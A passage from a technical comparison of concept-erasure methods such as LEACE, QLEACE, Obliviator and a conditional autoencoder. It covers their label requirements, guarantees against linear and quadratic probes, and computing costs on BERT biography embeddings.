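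### What the stronger methods cost

Every method compared here needs concept labels for fitting. The methods differ in what they need after fitting and in what has been proved about the result.

| Method | How it is fitted | Label needed to apply it | Probes covered by a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Closed form | No | Linear |
| MiMiC | Closed form | Yes | Quadratic |
| QLEACE | Short iteration | Yes | Quadratic |
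| LEACE, then LEOPARD | Gradient training | No | Linear |
| Obliviator | Repeated training | No | No general guarantee |
| MANCE++ | Repeated probe training | No | None |
| Conditional autoencoder | Gradient training | No | All, if independence is exact |

Users can check the guarantees of the closed-form methods by computing means and covariances. The autoencoder's theorem covers far more probes, but its main condition is what users want to establish. Checking that condition requires independence tests and probes, which can miss small effects.

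Computing time is a smaller obstacle. LEACE takes seconds. Simai and colleagues trained an autoencoder for 500 passes over the BERT biographies in about 9 minutes on one GPU, and they put the time for 15 rounds of Obliviator at about 25 minutes. MANCE++ took about 8 minutes on a far smaller set of biographies, mostly because it analyses the neighbourhood of every vector in every round.

A nonlinear eraser can be combined with a closed-form one. Running LEACE on the output of MANCE++ or the autoencoder would restore the guarantee against linear probes without needing labels for new examples. A guarantee against quadratic probes is harder to add. MiMiC and QLEACE would make the edit depend on the label again, which risks adding information about the class, and ALF-QLEACE would delete whole directions that the first eraser had kept.
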